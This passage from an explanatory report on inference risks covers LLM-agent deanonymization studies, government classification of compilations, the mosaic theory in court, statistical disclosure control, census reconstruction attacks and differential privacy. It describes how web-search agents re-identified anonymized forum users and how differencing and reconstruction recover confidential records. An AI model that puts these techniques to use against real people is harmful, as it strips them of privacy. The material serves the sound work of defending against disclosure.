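Agents can also work out who wrote an anonymous text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

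These people had not been trying to hide, so most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify. The method was also much weaker when the traces had less in common. In a separate test, the researchers set an automated system to skip uncertain matches, so that 99% of the matches it made were right. It linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, but only 2.8% of Reddit users across different film communities. An older method without language models linked 0.1% of the Hacker News accounts and none of the Reddit users.

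Lermen and colleagues argue that LLMs change the cost of deanonymization more than the skill involved, because a good investigator could use the same clues. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* supports this with an attack on the interviews with scientists that cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes per transcript. Faster, cheaper attacks weaken any database safeguard that relies on an attacker having little time. They also reduce the benefit of labelling only the conclusion Confidential, since an outsider can now reproduce it cheaply from the same Public sources.

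### What a defender can know about everyone else

The right label for a collection depends on what its readers already know, and Jajodia wrote that it is "impossible to determine precisely what a user 'knows'". Many researchers, including Denning, therefore made a *closed-world assumption*, which counts only deductions from information in the database. This makes the problem manageable but ignores what readers know from elsewhere. In the pharmacy's case, it would suggest that withholding the product guide protects Tom, even if a reader already knows what the guide says.

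Lipton and Wong (1984) warned that experts may know of patterns in a population that a database's owner has missed, and that anyone can draw on common knowledge. They advised security managers to study samples from databases about similar populations.

Garvey, Lunt and Stickel proposed estimating how much outside knowledge a deduction would need. A program tries to prove the secret from the data that users can see. If a fact is missing, the program may assume it, but it adds a penalty that grows the less likely a user is to know that fact. Deducing Tom's illness without the product guide requires one assumption, that people who buy glucose test strips usually have diabetes. Nearly everyone knows that, so the penalty is small and the other two tables are dangerous together. If the proof required Tom's private diary, the penalty would be large and the data owner might accept the risk.

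Somebody still has to set those prices. For now, the owner of a collection can instead attack it with a capable agent and see what the agent finds. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a way for people to check their own exposure, and they helped some volunteers get the original pages removed. If an agent deduces a protected fact for $3, the collection is plainly sensitive. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the collection is safe, as is also true of inversion.

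Harmless text can also become sensitive after release, without being changed, when related information is published. In the study of scientists' interviews, the agent could not identify one project with certainty, probably because its paper was still under review. But the agent did find earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors, so the interview may become identifiable when the new paper appears.

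An owner can still list the facts that need protection, test whether the released material reveals them, and record who has received what. Statistical offices face a related problem when someone subtracts one published total from another, and governments have written rules for collections of unclassified facts. In each case, the result of a check depends on what else is available at the time. The pharmacy's purchase log might pass in March, after order numbers replace customer numbers. It could fail in June because Tom has since reviewed, under his own name, a sun cream he bought in the same order as the test strips.

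## How have governments decided when a collection of unclassified facts is secret?

The US government has two rules for the problems that the dinner paragraph and the pharmacy's tables illustrate. Derivative classification covers new documents that draw on classified ones, and it resembles the highest-label rule. Classification by compilation covers collections of unclassified items, for which the highest-label rule fails.

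### Carrying markings forward

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. Only officials called original classification authorities may decide that new information belongs at one of these levels. Other staff who write with classified material practise *derivative classification*. They copy markings onto the new document from its sources or from a *classification guide*, which lists classified facts and their levels.

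The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings* sets out how to mark a document that draws on classified sources. The writer marks each portion, usually a paragraph, as Top Secret (TS), Secret (S), Confidential (C) or unclassified (U), according to its source. The whole document takes the highest level of any portion, so one Secret paragraph among nine unclassified ones makes a report Secret. The writer also lists the sources and copies their declassification date, using the latest if the dates differ.

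The portion markings make this much less wasteful than a single label per document. An analyst who uses only the unclassified paragraph of a Secret report can produce an unclassified document. Similarly, if the merger memo had a label on each paragraph, an assistant could take the time of Thursday's dinner from a Public paragraph without making the restaurant booking Restricted. The regulations require each marking to describe only its own portion, so a Secret sub-paragraph doesn't make the paragraph above it Secret, and a web page is marked for its own content, regardless of what it links to.

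The method depends on knowing which paragraph the writer used, which is harder with a database because one query may return records at several levels. The system must display the actual markings of the results if it can determine them. Otherwise, the page is marked at the highest level in the database, with a warning that some of the content may be less sensitive. Staff may not use a page marked this way as a source for derivative classification. Anyone who writes a document from query results has to find the proper markings and, if in doubt, ask the agency that created the database.

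The ban on reuse limits label creep. The default marking means only that the system couldn't determine the right level, so later documents should not copy it as if someone had chosen it. Without the ban, ten reports that drew on one page of results could all be marked Top Secret because of a record that none of them used. The drawback is that a person has to go back to the sources or the classification guide.

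### Classification by compilation

If every source is unclassified, there is no marking to carry forward. Section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, the presidential order that governs classification, still lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items on two conditions. The compilation must reveal an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and that association or relationship must meet the ordinary standard for secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive government secrecy, quotes the same two conditions from an earlier order.

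The intelligence agency's phone book could meet both conditions if the agency's size is secret, because the full book reveals the size and no single entry does. But if one entry reveals a secret by itself, such as the name of a hidden unit, that secret doesn't meet the second condition, and officials should classify the entry.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, adds requirements in its regulations. An original classification authority must determine that the additional association exists. Each unclassified portion keeps its (U) marking, while the overall marking shows the level of the compilation, so a document can be Secret even if every paragraph in it is unclassified. The document must also contain clear instructions on when its portions form a classified compilation and when they do not, which lets a reader tell which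 parts are safe to copy out.

A computer can't apply this rule automatically, as it can when taking the highest of several labels, because a person with authority must first identify the association. A dangerous combination that nobody anticipated stays unmarked until someone notices it.

The US Navy tried to make officials look for such combinations more often. In July 2008, it told them in a dozen instructions to consider classification by compilation when updating their guides, because Navy networks and websites held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the practice is open to misuse because it depends on even more subjective judgements than ordinary classification.

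### If an adversary can compile it too

*Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) makes the most careful case against classifying collections of unclassified facts. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, distinguished compilations by what the compiler contributes. Some compilers only gather and arrange existing facts, as a clerk could, for example by drawing a map of land ownership from public records or listing the titles of a year's reports. Others add substantive value, for example by picking out the reliable measurements from a larger set or commenting on their accuracy.

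Quist accepted that an expert's additions may be secret, or may make the rest secret by association. But Quist argued that officials should leave a compilation unclassified if every component is unclassified and the compiler adds nothing. An adversary can collect and arrange the same items, so classifying the compilation costs money without protecting anything. It also makes people take real secrets less seriously.

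Quist's argument rests on what nuclear officials call the *keystone principle*, which forbids splitting classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle together show a secret picture, at least one piece has to be secret. A compilation that reveals a secret is therefore evidence of an earlier mistake, and the remedy is to classify one or more of its components. Database researchers proposed much the same remedy, which was to restrict at least one item in each set of items that would together reveal a secret.

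Quist also offered an arithmetical argument, which is weaker. If releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and releasing an unclassified item does 0, then releasing any number of unclassified items does 0 in total. This assumes that the damage from a collection is the sum of the damage from its parts, which is the point in dispute. For two items a and b, such as the pharmacy's prize list and purchase log, damage D may instead satisfy:

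D(a and b together) > D(a) + D(b)

Quist's objection to vague limits is much stronger. A later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* discusses guidance under which a "substantially complete" list of certain communications-security materials was classified, although the individual inventory reports were not. Nobody had defined whether that meant 75%, 95% or 99% of the items. The paper also cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves unclear whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 would be classified. Whoever picks the number makes an original classification decision, which the staff who use the guides have no authority to make.

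The same chapter suggests that portion marking may lead writers to consider each paragraph alone and overlook what the paragraphs reveal together. Officials then need the compilation rule to correct the error. Partly for this reason, the US Department of Energy did not mark individual paragraphs in documents about nuclear weapons secrets. A retrieval system that splits documents into passages and labels each one separately could have the same problem.

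In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a 1982 case that Quist discusses, the Army used both remedies. A reporter asked for readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units. An Army regulation listed a single unit's rating as unclassified, but the Army argued that the full set was secret. The trial judge ordered its release, reasoning that different people could each request one unit's rating. The Army replied that it would have noticed such a scheme, and an appeals court ruled for the Army. Meanwhile, the Army had changed its regulation to make each unit's rating Confidential, which is the remedy that Quist recommends.

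That remedy is right when an adversary can easily obtain all the pieces, but it is less practical when people need the pieces for everyday work, as with the phone book. Restricting the collection may then at least slow an adversary down. Quist considered an exception for compilations that take substantial effort to produce and rejected it, partly because copyright and trade-secret law generally don't protect effort alone. But those laws determine ownership, and a delay of several months can matter to a military planner regardless of who owns the list. The better objection today is that agents like the one in *Profiling for Pennies* can do the compiling quickly and cheaply, so the delay is short.

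### The hydrogen bomb in a magazine

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said the article came from public sources and interviews. The government disputed that everything in it was already public. It also argued that it could suppress even public information if someone combined it into something that threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

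A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. Later that year, a newspaper printed a letter in which an amateur researcher described much the same design, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on whether a synthesis of public facts can be secret.

Morland's article was more than a clerk's compilation under Quist's distinction, because choosing the right facts and working out how they fit together took judgement. The case therefore doesn't contradict Quist's rule, and the letter supports the practical point behind it, since blocking one synthesis did not stop another person from producing a similar one.

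### The mosaic theory in court

The government uses similar reasoning, known as the *mosaic theory*, to argue that it may withhold an item that is harmless on its own because an adversary could combine it with others. It has often made this argument when people sue for information, and judges have to decide how far to trust its account of what an adversary could infer.

The best-known statement of the theory comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over two programmes of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's interception service. The NSA had searched international messages for names on watchlists, which at various times included about 1,200 Americans. To pursue their case, the plaintiffs needed to know whether the NSA had intercepted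 their messages, but the government refused to confirm or deny it.

The government argued that a foreign organisation that had written to several of the plaintiffs would know which communication circuits it had used. If it then learned which plaintiffs' messages the NSA had intercepted, it might work out which circuits the agency monitored. For example, if the NSA had intercepted every message sent through Paris and none sent through London, the organisation could infer this from a list of names that mentioned neither city.

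The court compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" and accepted the government's claim in full. The trial judge had accepted it for one programme but not for the other, SHAMROCK, which congressional hearings had already described at length. Judge David Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, complained that his colleagues had taken the government's statements at face value. In another lawsuit, the government had admitted that the NSA had acquired six of one man's messages. Bazelon also objected that the ruling could shield unlawful surveillance, because the plaintiffs couldn't challenge the surveillance without the withheld information.

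The secret was easier to identify in *CIA v. Sims*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court case. Between 1953 and 1966, the CIA paid for research on brainwashing and interrogation under the code name MKULTRA. An attorney and a doctor asked for the names of the people and institutions that had done the work. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, there were 185 private researchers and at least 80 institutions. The CIA named the 59 institutions that agreed to be identified, and withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the researchers.

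The Court held that a law on protecting intelligence sources covered the researchers. It also let the CIA withhold the names of their institutions, because an observer who knew about the project could often deduce who had worked on it there. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the CIA's director knew "the whole picture", as judges did not, and deserved great deference. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but thought the Court had defined an intelligence source far too broadly. He pointed out that the CIA could have relied on the exemption for properly classified information, which comes with more oversight.

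After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government used the theory to justify much broader secrecy. It closed all deportation hearings in cases it called "special interest", and newspapers sued to attend. Officials argued that terrorists could assemble details from many hearings into a picture of the investigation. They said that even an omission might help, because if the evidence against a member of a terrorist group did not mention a planned attack, the rest of the group could infer that investigators didn't know about it.

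In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the government. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that the court asked whether deportation hearings had traditionally been open and whether openness helped them work well, and answered yes to both. The judges accepted that some disclosures could harm the investigation. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. Ashcroft* records that the closure order failed because it was too broad and required no findings about individual cases. The court also worried that the government could use the mosaic argument to close any public hearing.

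Two months later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result, holding by two votes to one that the press and public had no constitutional right to attend deportation hearings. It conceded that the FBI's account of the danger was somewhat speculative, but would not second-guess security concerns that seemed credible. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft* welcomed the Supreme Court's decision to leave that ruling in place, which left the two appeals courts in disagreement. Both took the danger seriously, but only the Sixth Circuit required the government to justify secrecy for each hearing.

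The D.C. Circuit's *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003) concerned the names of people detained during the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The government had held more than 700 people on immigration charges, and others on criminal charges or as witnesses. Public-interest groups requested the names, citing press reports of mistreatment. The trial judge ordered the government to release the names and rejected its mosaic argument. The judge reasoned that the exemption for law-enforcement records required the court to assess each disclosure individually, and that the mosaic theory applied only to the exemption for classified information.

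The appeals court reversed that decision two to one, reasoning that terrorist groups knew roughly where their members had been, so a complete list would show them which places and people investigators had focused on. The plaintiffs replied that the groups probably already knew who was missing. The court answered that it could not assess that claim, that an official list would remove any doubt, and that some detainees were acquaintances of terrorists rather than members of a group.

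Judge David Tatel dissented. He accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some of the information, but thought it had to specify which. The law required the government to divide the records into categories distinct enough for a judge to see how releasing each one would interfere with the investigation. Tatel wrote that the court had "converted deference into acquiescence" by filling gaps in the government's case with its own assumptions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'* (2004) reported.

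The ruling gave the government more freedom than the compilation rule does. To classify a set of unclassified items under that rule, an official with the right authority has to identify the association the items reveal and explain when it arises. The government did not rely on the exemption for classified information in this case, so it could keep the list secret without taking those steps.

### Could anyone prove a mosaic claim wrong?

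Critics such as the legal scholars David Pozen and Jameel Jaffer argue that mosaic claims invite judges to defer because nobody can disprove them. If an item looks harmless, the government can reply that it would look different to someone with the other pieces. If earlier disclosures have caused no harm, the government can say that the adversary may still be missing a piece. In 2005, Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but objected to how agencies applied it.

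The government replies that judges see only fragments. This is a fair point, since the government understands its own secrets better than a judge does and may have good intelligence about its adversaries. But it doesn't know everything they know, so it is still making a prediction, and a prediction deserves more trust when somebody could check it.

The notation used earlier for outside knowledge makes the claim more precise. Let X be the secret, Z the item that someone has requested and W what the adversary already has. The claim is that Z tells the adversary something about X that W does not:

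I(X;Z|W) > 0

Even a tiny amount of information would satisfy this, so the government would also have to show that the gain is large enough to matter. To make its claim testable, it would need to specify:

1. the secret, in terms narrow enough to tell whether someone has discovered it;
2. the other pieces, including those that are already public and those it assumes the adversary has;
3. the steps that lead from the pieces to the secret, and the skill and time they require;
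4. how much harder those steps would be without the requested item;
5. a date or event after which the item would no longer help.

An agency could then run an experiment. In *Sims*, the CIA could have given two groups of analysts everything publicly known about MKULTRA, and given only one group the names of the 21 institutions. If that group identified many more researchers, the CIA would have been right to withhold the names, but if both groups identified the same researchers, withholding them would have achieved nothing. AI agents could now run both versions many times at little cost, although an agency would have to check that their training data did not already contain the answer.

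By this standard, the claim about institutions in *Sims* was the strongest of those that reached the courts, because it concerned a definite secret (a researcher's name) that could be found in a few steps. The claim in *Halkin* was also fairly specific, but the judges never asked how much the SHAMROCK hearings had already revealed. The claim in the detainee case was the weakest, because a "composite picture" of an investigation is too vague to test and the court accepted that almost every name contributed to it.

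*American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, a 1987 case that Quist describes, concerned the Pentagon's decision to classify bulletins that listed unclassified titles of technical reports. The appeals court accepted that such a compilation could be secret, but it sent the case back to settle questions that evidence could answer, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries. If they did, the bulletins would have added much less to what an adversary could learn.

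A serious objection to demanding more detail, raised in *Sims*, is that even explaining why something is secret can help a foreign intelligence service. But the government can give that explanation to a judge in private, as it did in *Halkin*. Another difficulty is that an adversary may hold pieces that no experiment includes. Even so, under the test the government would have to say what extra knowledge it assumes the adversary has, and a judge could ask whether that assumption is reasonable.

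### Language models and classified material

Language models make both rules harder to apply. Derivative classification depends on tracing each passage to a source, which is difficult when a model blends many sources into one sentence. Compilation depends on an official identifying the dangerous association in advance, but a model can produce combinations that nobody considered.

The Pentagon was working on a classification guide for language models in 2024. A guide can list associations that officials already know to be secret, and a program could check answers against it. But an analyst might ask a model about a hundred unclassified maintenance reports and get an answer revealing that a type of submarine can't currently go to sea. If the guide doesn't list that association, the analyst has no marking to copy and no authority to create one. Under Executive Order 13526, people in this position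 send the information to an agency with the authority to classify it, and protect it as if it were classified until that agency decides.

In 2026, the Pentagon planned to train models on classified data. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its *weights*, to fit millions of passages at once. Weights can't be marked paragraph by paragraph as a document can, and nobody can reliably tell which document shaped a given answer. The nearest existing rule is probably the one for storage devices, which take the highest classification of anything they contain. Under that rule, a model trained on a Top Secret report would be Top Secret. If the agency couldn't separate the report's influence from the rest, all of the model's answers would be Top Secret too, including routine ones about formatting a spreadsheet. An agency could reduce this overclassification by training a separate model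 for each level. It could also leave the documents out of training and retrieve them when needed, which would at least let the system use their portion markings.

The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) deals mainly with what goes into AI systems. It bars agency staff from entering classified information into any system that connects to the internet, relies on infrastructure outside the agency's control, or lacks approval for such material. The ban also covers *controlled unclassified information*, which is not classified but still requires protection. The notice distinguishes between systems that keep learning from their users and systems that stay fixed. It advises agencies to involve their security and classification staff before allowing protected material on either.

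The notice gives no specific rule for marking output, but it reminds agencies that existing orders and regulations apply, and those already require markings on electronic output. An AI answer that draws on stored documents is much like the result of a database query. If the system can trace the answer to particular portions of those documents, it can carry their markings forward. If it can't, the query rule suggests marking the answer at the highest level in the collection, adding a warning, and banning its use as a source for marking later documents.

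If that ban applied to agents, which build on their own saved answers, they would have to return to the original documents whenever they needed a marking. The regulations are less strict about human drafts, called working papers. A draft needs only a date and the highest classification of its contents until someone files it permanently, releases it outside the office or keeps it for more than 180 days. After that, it needs the full markings of a finished document. An agency could treat an agent's notes the same way, giving them a rough label during the task and a proper review before they enter long-term memory.

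## How do statistical offices decide that a derived figure is safe to publish?

A national statistical office treats each figure as confidential until it passes a test, a practice called *statistical disclosure control*. Under the highest-label rule used for classified material, a new document keeps its source's marking until someone with authority removes it. That rule would stop a statistical office from publishing anything, because all its figures come from forms that people and firms filled in on a promise of confidentiality. The Census Bureau's *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy* defines disclosure as a release that "reveals information or permits deduction of information" about a respondent, so the tests have to cover what a reader could deduce from a figure as well as what it reveals directly.

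Unlike an official who classifies compilations, a statistical office knows in advance what it must protect, because it holds the respondents' answers. A program can therefore test whether each figure would reveal any of them.

### Tests for a single figure

Suppose an office wants to publish the total sales of bakeries in each town. If a town has one bakery, the total is that bakery's sales. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own sales and get the other's. Offices therefore set a *threshold*, a minimum number of contributors (commonly between three and ten), and withhold any figure with fewer.

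A threshold depends only on the number of contributors, not how much each one adds. Suppose ten bakeries had total sales of $100,000. The largest sold $80,000, the second largest $15,000 and the other eight $5,000 combined. The total passes a threshold of ten, but the owner of the second bakery can subtract their own sales from it and conclude that the largest sold at most $85,000, which is only $5,000 above the true figure.

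The *p% rule* catches this. If T is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, the total is unsafe when:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the error in the second owner's estimate, and the right side is the smallest error the office will accept. With p = 10, the error is 100 − 80 − 15 = 5 and the office requires at least 8, so it withholds the total. If the eight small bakeries had sold 10 instead of 5, the total would have passed. The rule uses the second-largest contributor because nobody else in the cell can make as good an estimate alone.

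A count of people can also reveal personal information when everyone in a group has the same result, even if the count is well above the threshold. If a table shows that all twelve workers at a depot failed a drug test, anyone who knows a worker there learns that person's result. Offices therefore have to look for such groups as well as for small cells.

### Why one gap in a table is not enough

Suppose the bakeries of Northtown fail the p% rule and the office deletes their total from this table of sales.

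| | Bakeries | Garages | Hotels | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Southtown | 40 | 30 | 60 | 130 |
| Easttown | 25 | 45 | 10 | 80 |
| All | 85 | 125 | 100 | 310 |

Deleting this figure doesn't hide it, because a reader can work out 100 − 50 − 30 = 20. If the office also deletes Northtown's garages, the reader can work them out from the garage column and then recover the bakeries as before. The office has to delete at least two figures in every affected row and column. Deleting the bakery and garage figures for both Northtown and Southtown would be enough. The extra deletions are called *complementary suppression*, and here the office deletes three safe figures to protect one unsafe one.

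Even then, the reader can narrow down the missing figure. The four gaps must still add up to the published totals, and none can be negative, so Northtown's bakeries sold between 0 and 60. If the office had instead deleted the bakeries and hotels of Northtown and Easttown, the range would have been 10 to 45. An office has to choose gaps that keep the range wide enough while deleting as little as possible. This is much like choosing which database items to restrict in Lin's method. The office must also leave the same gaps in every other table that contains those figures.

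### Subtracting one answer from another

Suppose a company's assistant may report average pay for any group of five or more. In March, the ten people in the sales team earn an average of 50,000. One of them leaves, nobody's pay changes, and in April the remaining nine average 48,000. Anyone who saw both answers can calculate what the tenth person earned:

10 × 50,000 − 9 × 48,000 = 68,000

This is called *differencing*. Both averages are well above the threshold, so checking each one separately would have let them through. A colleague could also do this without anyone resigning, by asking for the average for the whole team and the average for everyone under 60, if only one person is 60 or older.

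Rounding helps to some extent. If the assistant rounds averages to the nearest thousand, the total for ten people could be off by up to 5,000 and the total for nine by up to 4,500, so the colleague learns only that the salary lies between 58,500 and 77,500. More questions about overlapping groups could narrow that range.

The more reliable defence is to compare each new answer with everything already released. A statistical office can do much of this in advance because it chooses which tables to publish and can keep to fixed areas and age bands. An assistant that accepts any question can't do these checks in advance, and it has all the problems of keeping query histories, including the risk that colleagues combine their answers.

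### Rebuilding the records

With more answers, an attacker can recover a whole database. Suppose a clinic refuses to discuss individual patients but reports how many in any pair have diabetes. It reports one for Ana and Ben, one for Ben and Cleo, and two for Ana and Cleo. Ana and Cleo therefore have diabetes and Ben does not.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that small errors in the answers do not prevent this. In their setting, a database holds one yes-or-no secret for each of n people, and an attacker asks how many people in various random groups have a "yes". The attacker then looks for any set of records that roughly fits all the answers. A set that was wrong about many people would give a clearly wrong count for at least one group, so any set that fits must be nearly right. To stop the attack, the errors must be about the square root of n, or roughly 100 in a database of 10,000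 people.

The US Census Bureau tested this on its own publications. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, nearly 500 for each person. Before publishing them, the Bureau had swapped some households' records between locations. It still considered the swapped records confidential and released only a 10% sample, which identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it published tables for individual census blocks, some of which had one resident. In effect, it labelled the tables as much less sensitive than the records they came from.

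The researchers took 34 of the 180 sets of tables and treated each published count as an equation about the unknown records. Optimisation software then found records that satisfied all the equations. In one Alabama block of 16 people, the tables showed one man aged 67 to 69, one white man aged 67 to 69 and no Hispanic residents. Someone who knew that a man of 68 lived there could conclude that he was white and non-Hispanic, a combination nobody had published for him. The same method reproduced the other 15 records.

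### What the census attack showed

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to the Bureau's earlier claim that reconstruction could identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives the records different identities. On this view, a match with a named person proved little unless the Bureau could show that its reconstruction was the only one that fit, or that most of them agreed.

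Abowd and colleagues measure how far two reconstructions of the same block can differ. In 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they cannot differ in sex, race, ethnicity or age band. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records can differ. An attacker can calculate these limits from the published tables alone, and so knows which blocks have been reconstructed with certainty. Without two extra tables about race, the number of people in fully determined blocks fell from 97 million to 83 million.

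Abowd and colleagues tested other critics' claim that the attack does no better than guessing. The suspicion is reasonable, because on a block where nearly everyone is white, "white" is a good guess for anybody. The test therefore covered only people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block, so guessing that combination would be wrong for every one of them. The fully determined blocks contained 3.4 million such people, and the attack inferred their actual census answers with 95% accuracy.

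This settles the narrower question in the Bureau's favour, since adding up records into tables did not keep them confidential. But 3.4 million is about 1% of the population, far below the 179 million in the claim Muralidhar criticised. The attacker also needs a good list of names, addresses, sexes and ages, and learns only race and ethnicity, which many people do not hide. Abowd and colleagues reply that the method would work equally well on more sensitive answers, such as whether a child is adopted or a household has more people than its lease allows.

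### Differential privacy

The threshold and the p% rule test whether a particular reader can make a particular calculation. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect a release, whatever the reader knows or calculates. A method M that produces a random output satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs:

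Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. If both were zero, the output would be equally likely with or without any given record, so it couldn't reveal anything about the data.

Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is an even chance that Tom's record is in the database. With ε = 0.5, the release can multiply the odds by at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to at most 62%. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148 and confidence can reach 99.3%. Differential privacy with a large ε may therefore protect very little.

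For a simple count, the usual method is to add random noise whose average size is 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the published count is off by 2 on average. This error hardly matters for a town of 20,000 people but matters a great deal for a block of 16.

Privacy losses add up. If one database produces k releases with losses ε₁ to ε_k, the total loss is at most:

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

Ten releases at ε = 0.5 therefore have a total privacy loss of at most 5, and an attacker who could have reached 62% confidence from one release might reach 99.3% from all ten. (More refined theorems give a smaller total for long series, but with a slightly larger δ.) To keep the total at 0.5, an office would have to limit each release to a loss of 0.05, which raises the average error in each count from 2 to 20. The rule lets the office account for differencing and reconstruction together, because it covers anything anyone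 could do with the ten releases.

Once the office has released an output, later processing cannot increase ε unless it uses the original data again. The guarantee also holds whatever a reader already knows. Differential privacy would not have kept Terry Gross's height secret, since the average height of Lithuanian women would be much the same whether or not any particular woman was in the database. It limits only how much a person's own record adds to what a reader can learn, which is the part an office can control.

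### The Census Bureau gives up noise

The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 Census. Abowd and colleagues, most of them current or former Bureau staff, compared it with suppression and heavier swapping. They found that only differential privacy both defeated their attack and kept the figures accurate enough for drawing voting districts.

In June 2026, the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, ruled this method out. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids *noise infusion*, which it defines as adding random values to a dataset, in any statistical product of the Bureau or its sister agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two agencies must prefer *coarsening*, such as rounding or wider age bands, and may use suppression only as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau accepts that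 the ban also covers swapping and most synthetic data. It plans to show a trial version of the 2030 Census tables in mid-2027 and to convert its largest yearly survey, the American Community Survey, by 2029. Figures already published stay as they are.

The case for the order is that noise makes statistics less accurate and is hard to explain to the people who use them. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports another argument from a public meeting with the Bureau's leaders, that readers can see where an office has rounded or withheld a figure but cannot see noise. Hart also rightly points out that the Bureau's staff had long presented the value of ε as a technical matter, although choosing it means deciding how much risk of disclosure to accept, which is a policy choice.

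Critics don't dispute that the government may put accuracy first. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that banning noise doesn't remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that the Bureau still reads the law as forbidding it to publish anything that allows reconstruction and identification of respondents. If exact tables allow this and the Bureau may not add noise to them, it has to publish fewer or less detailed tables. The Bureau last released a file for drawing voting districts without noise in 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures for only some areas.

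Small places will probably lose the most. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026) notes that the Bureau developed noise methods from the 1970s onwards to publish more about them. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from the data users' association APDU, gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and even county figures may become hard to publish. School planners need the number of children at each age, so a ten-year age band is of little use to them.

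The order has already disrupted the American Community Survey. In August, the Bureau postponed the survey's one-year figures without setting a new date. It later scheduled them for 29 October (Census Bureau, 2026). As of 4 December, it was aiming to release the five-year figures in January 2027 (Census Bureau, 2026).

The critics have the stronger case on method. Coarse, exact figures can be safe, but someone has to show that the full set of figures does not determine the individual records. The 2010 tables met the rules of their time but did not pass that test. According to Hart, the Bureau has not yet said what method will replace its accounting of privacy loss. Until it does, nobody outside the Bureau can tell whether the new tables are safer than the old ones or only less detailed.

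### Checking what researchers take away

Offices and hospitals also let approved researchers work with confidential records inside a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system. Scotland, for example, runs a network of them for health records. Researchers can look at individual records there, but nothing leaves, including tables and charts, until staff have checked it. Staff can check how many patients each figure is based on and whether someone could subtract it from a figure already released to another project to work out confidential information.

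Manual checking works for tables because a trained person can see a cell with two patients in it, but it works badly for a machine-learning model trained on the same records. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that most models are far too complex to check manually, and that finding nothing disclosive in one is no evidence that it is safe. At the time, trusted research environments had no mature process for releasing models. Some kinds of model are plainly unsafe to a checker who knows how they work. For instance, a nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up similar cases, so its file contains the patients' records.

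The checker can test other models by attacking them. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) introduces SACRO-ML, a set of programs that run simulated attacks on a trained model before its release. One program tests for *membership inference*, working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The tester trains many similar models, some with that record and some without it, and notes how confident each model's prediction is for the record. If the model awaiting release is as confident as the models trained on the record, the person was probably in its training data.

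SACRO-ML also includes checks before training, so that researchers don't spend weeks on a model that they could never take out. The attacks let staff measure a risk that they previously had only an opinion about. As with embeddings, though, a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe.

### A guarantee for summaries of chats

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied differential privacy to the problem that Clio tries to solve, describing what many people use a chatbot for. Clio's protection depends on how well language models follow instructions. Urania uses language models too, but its guarantee holds even if they behave badly. It works as follows:

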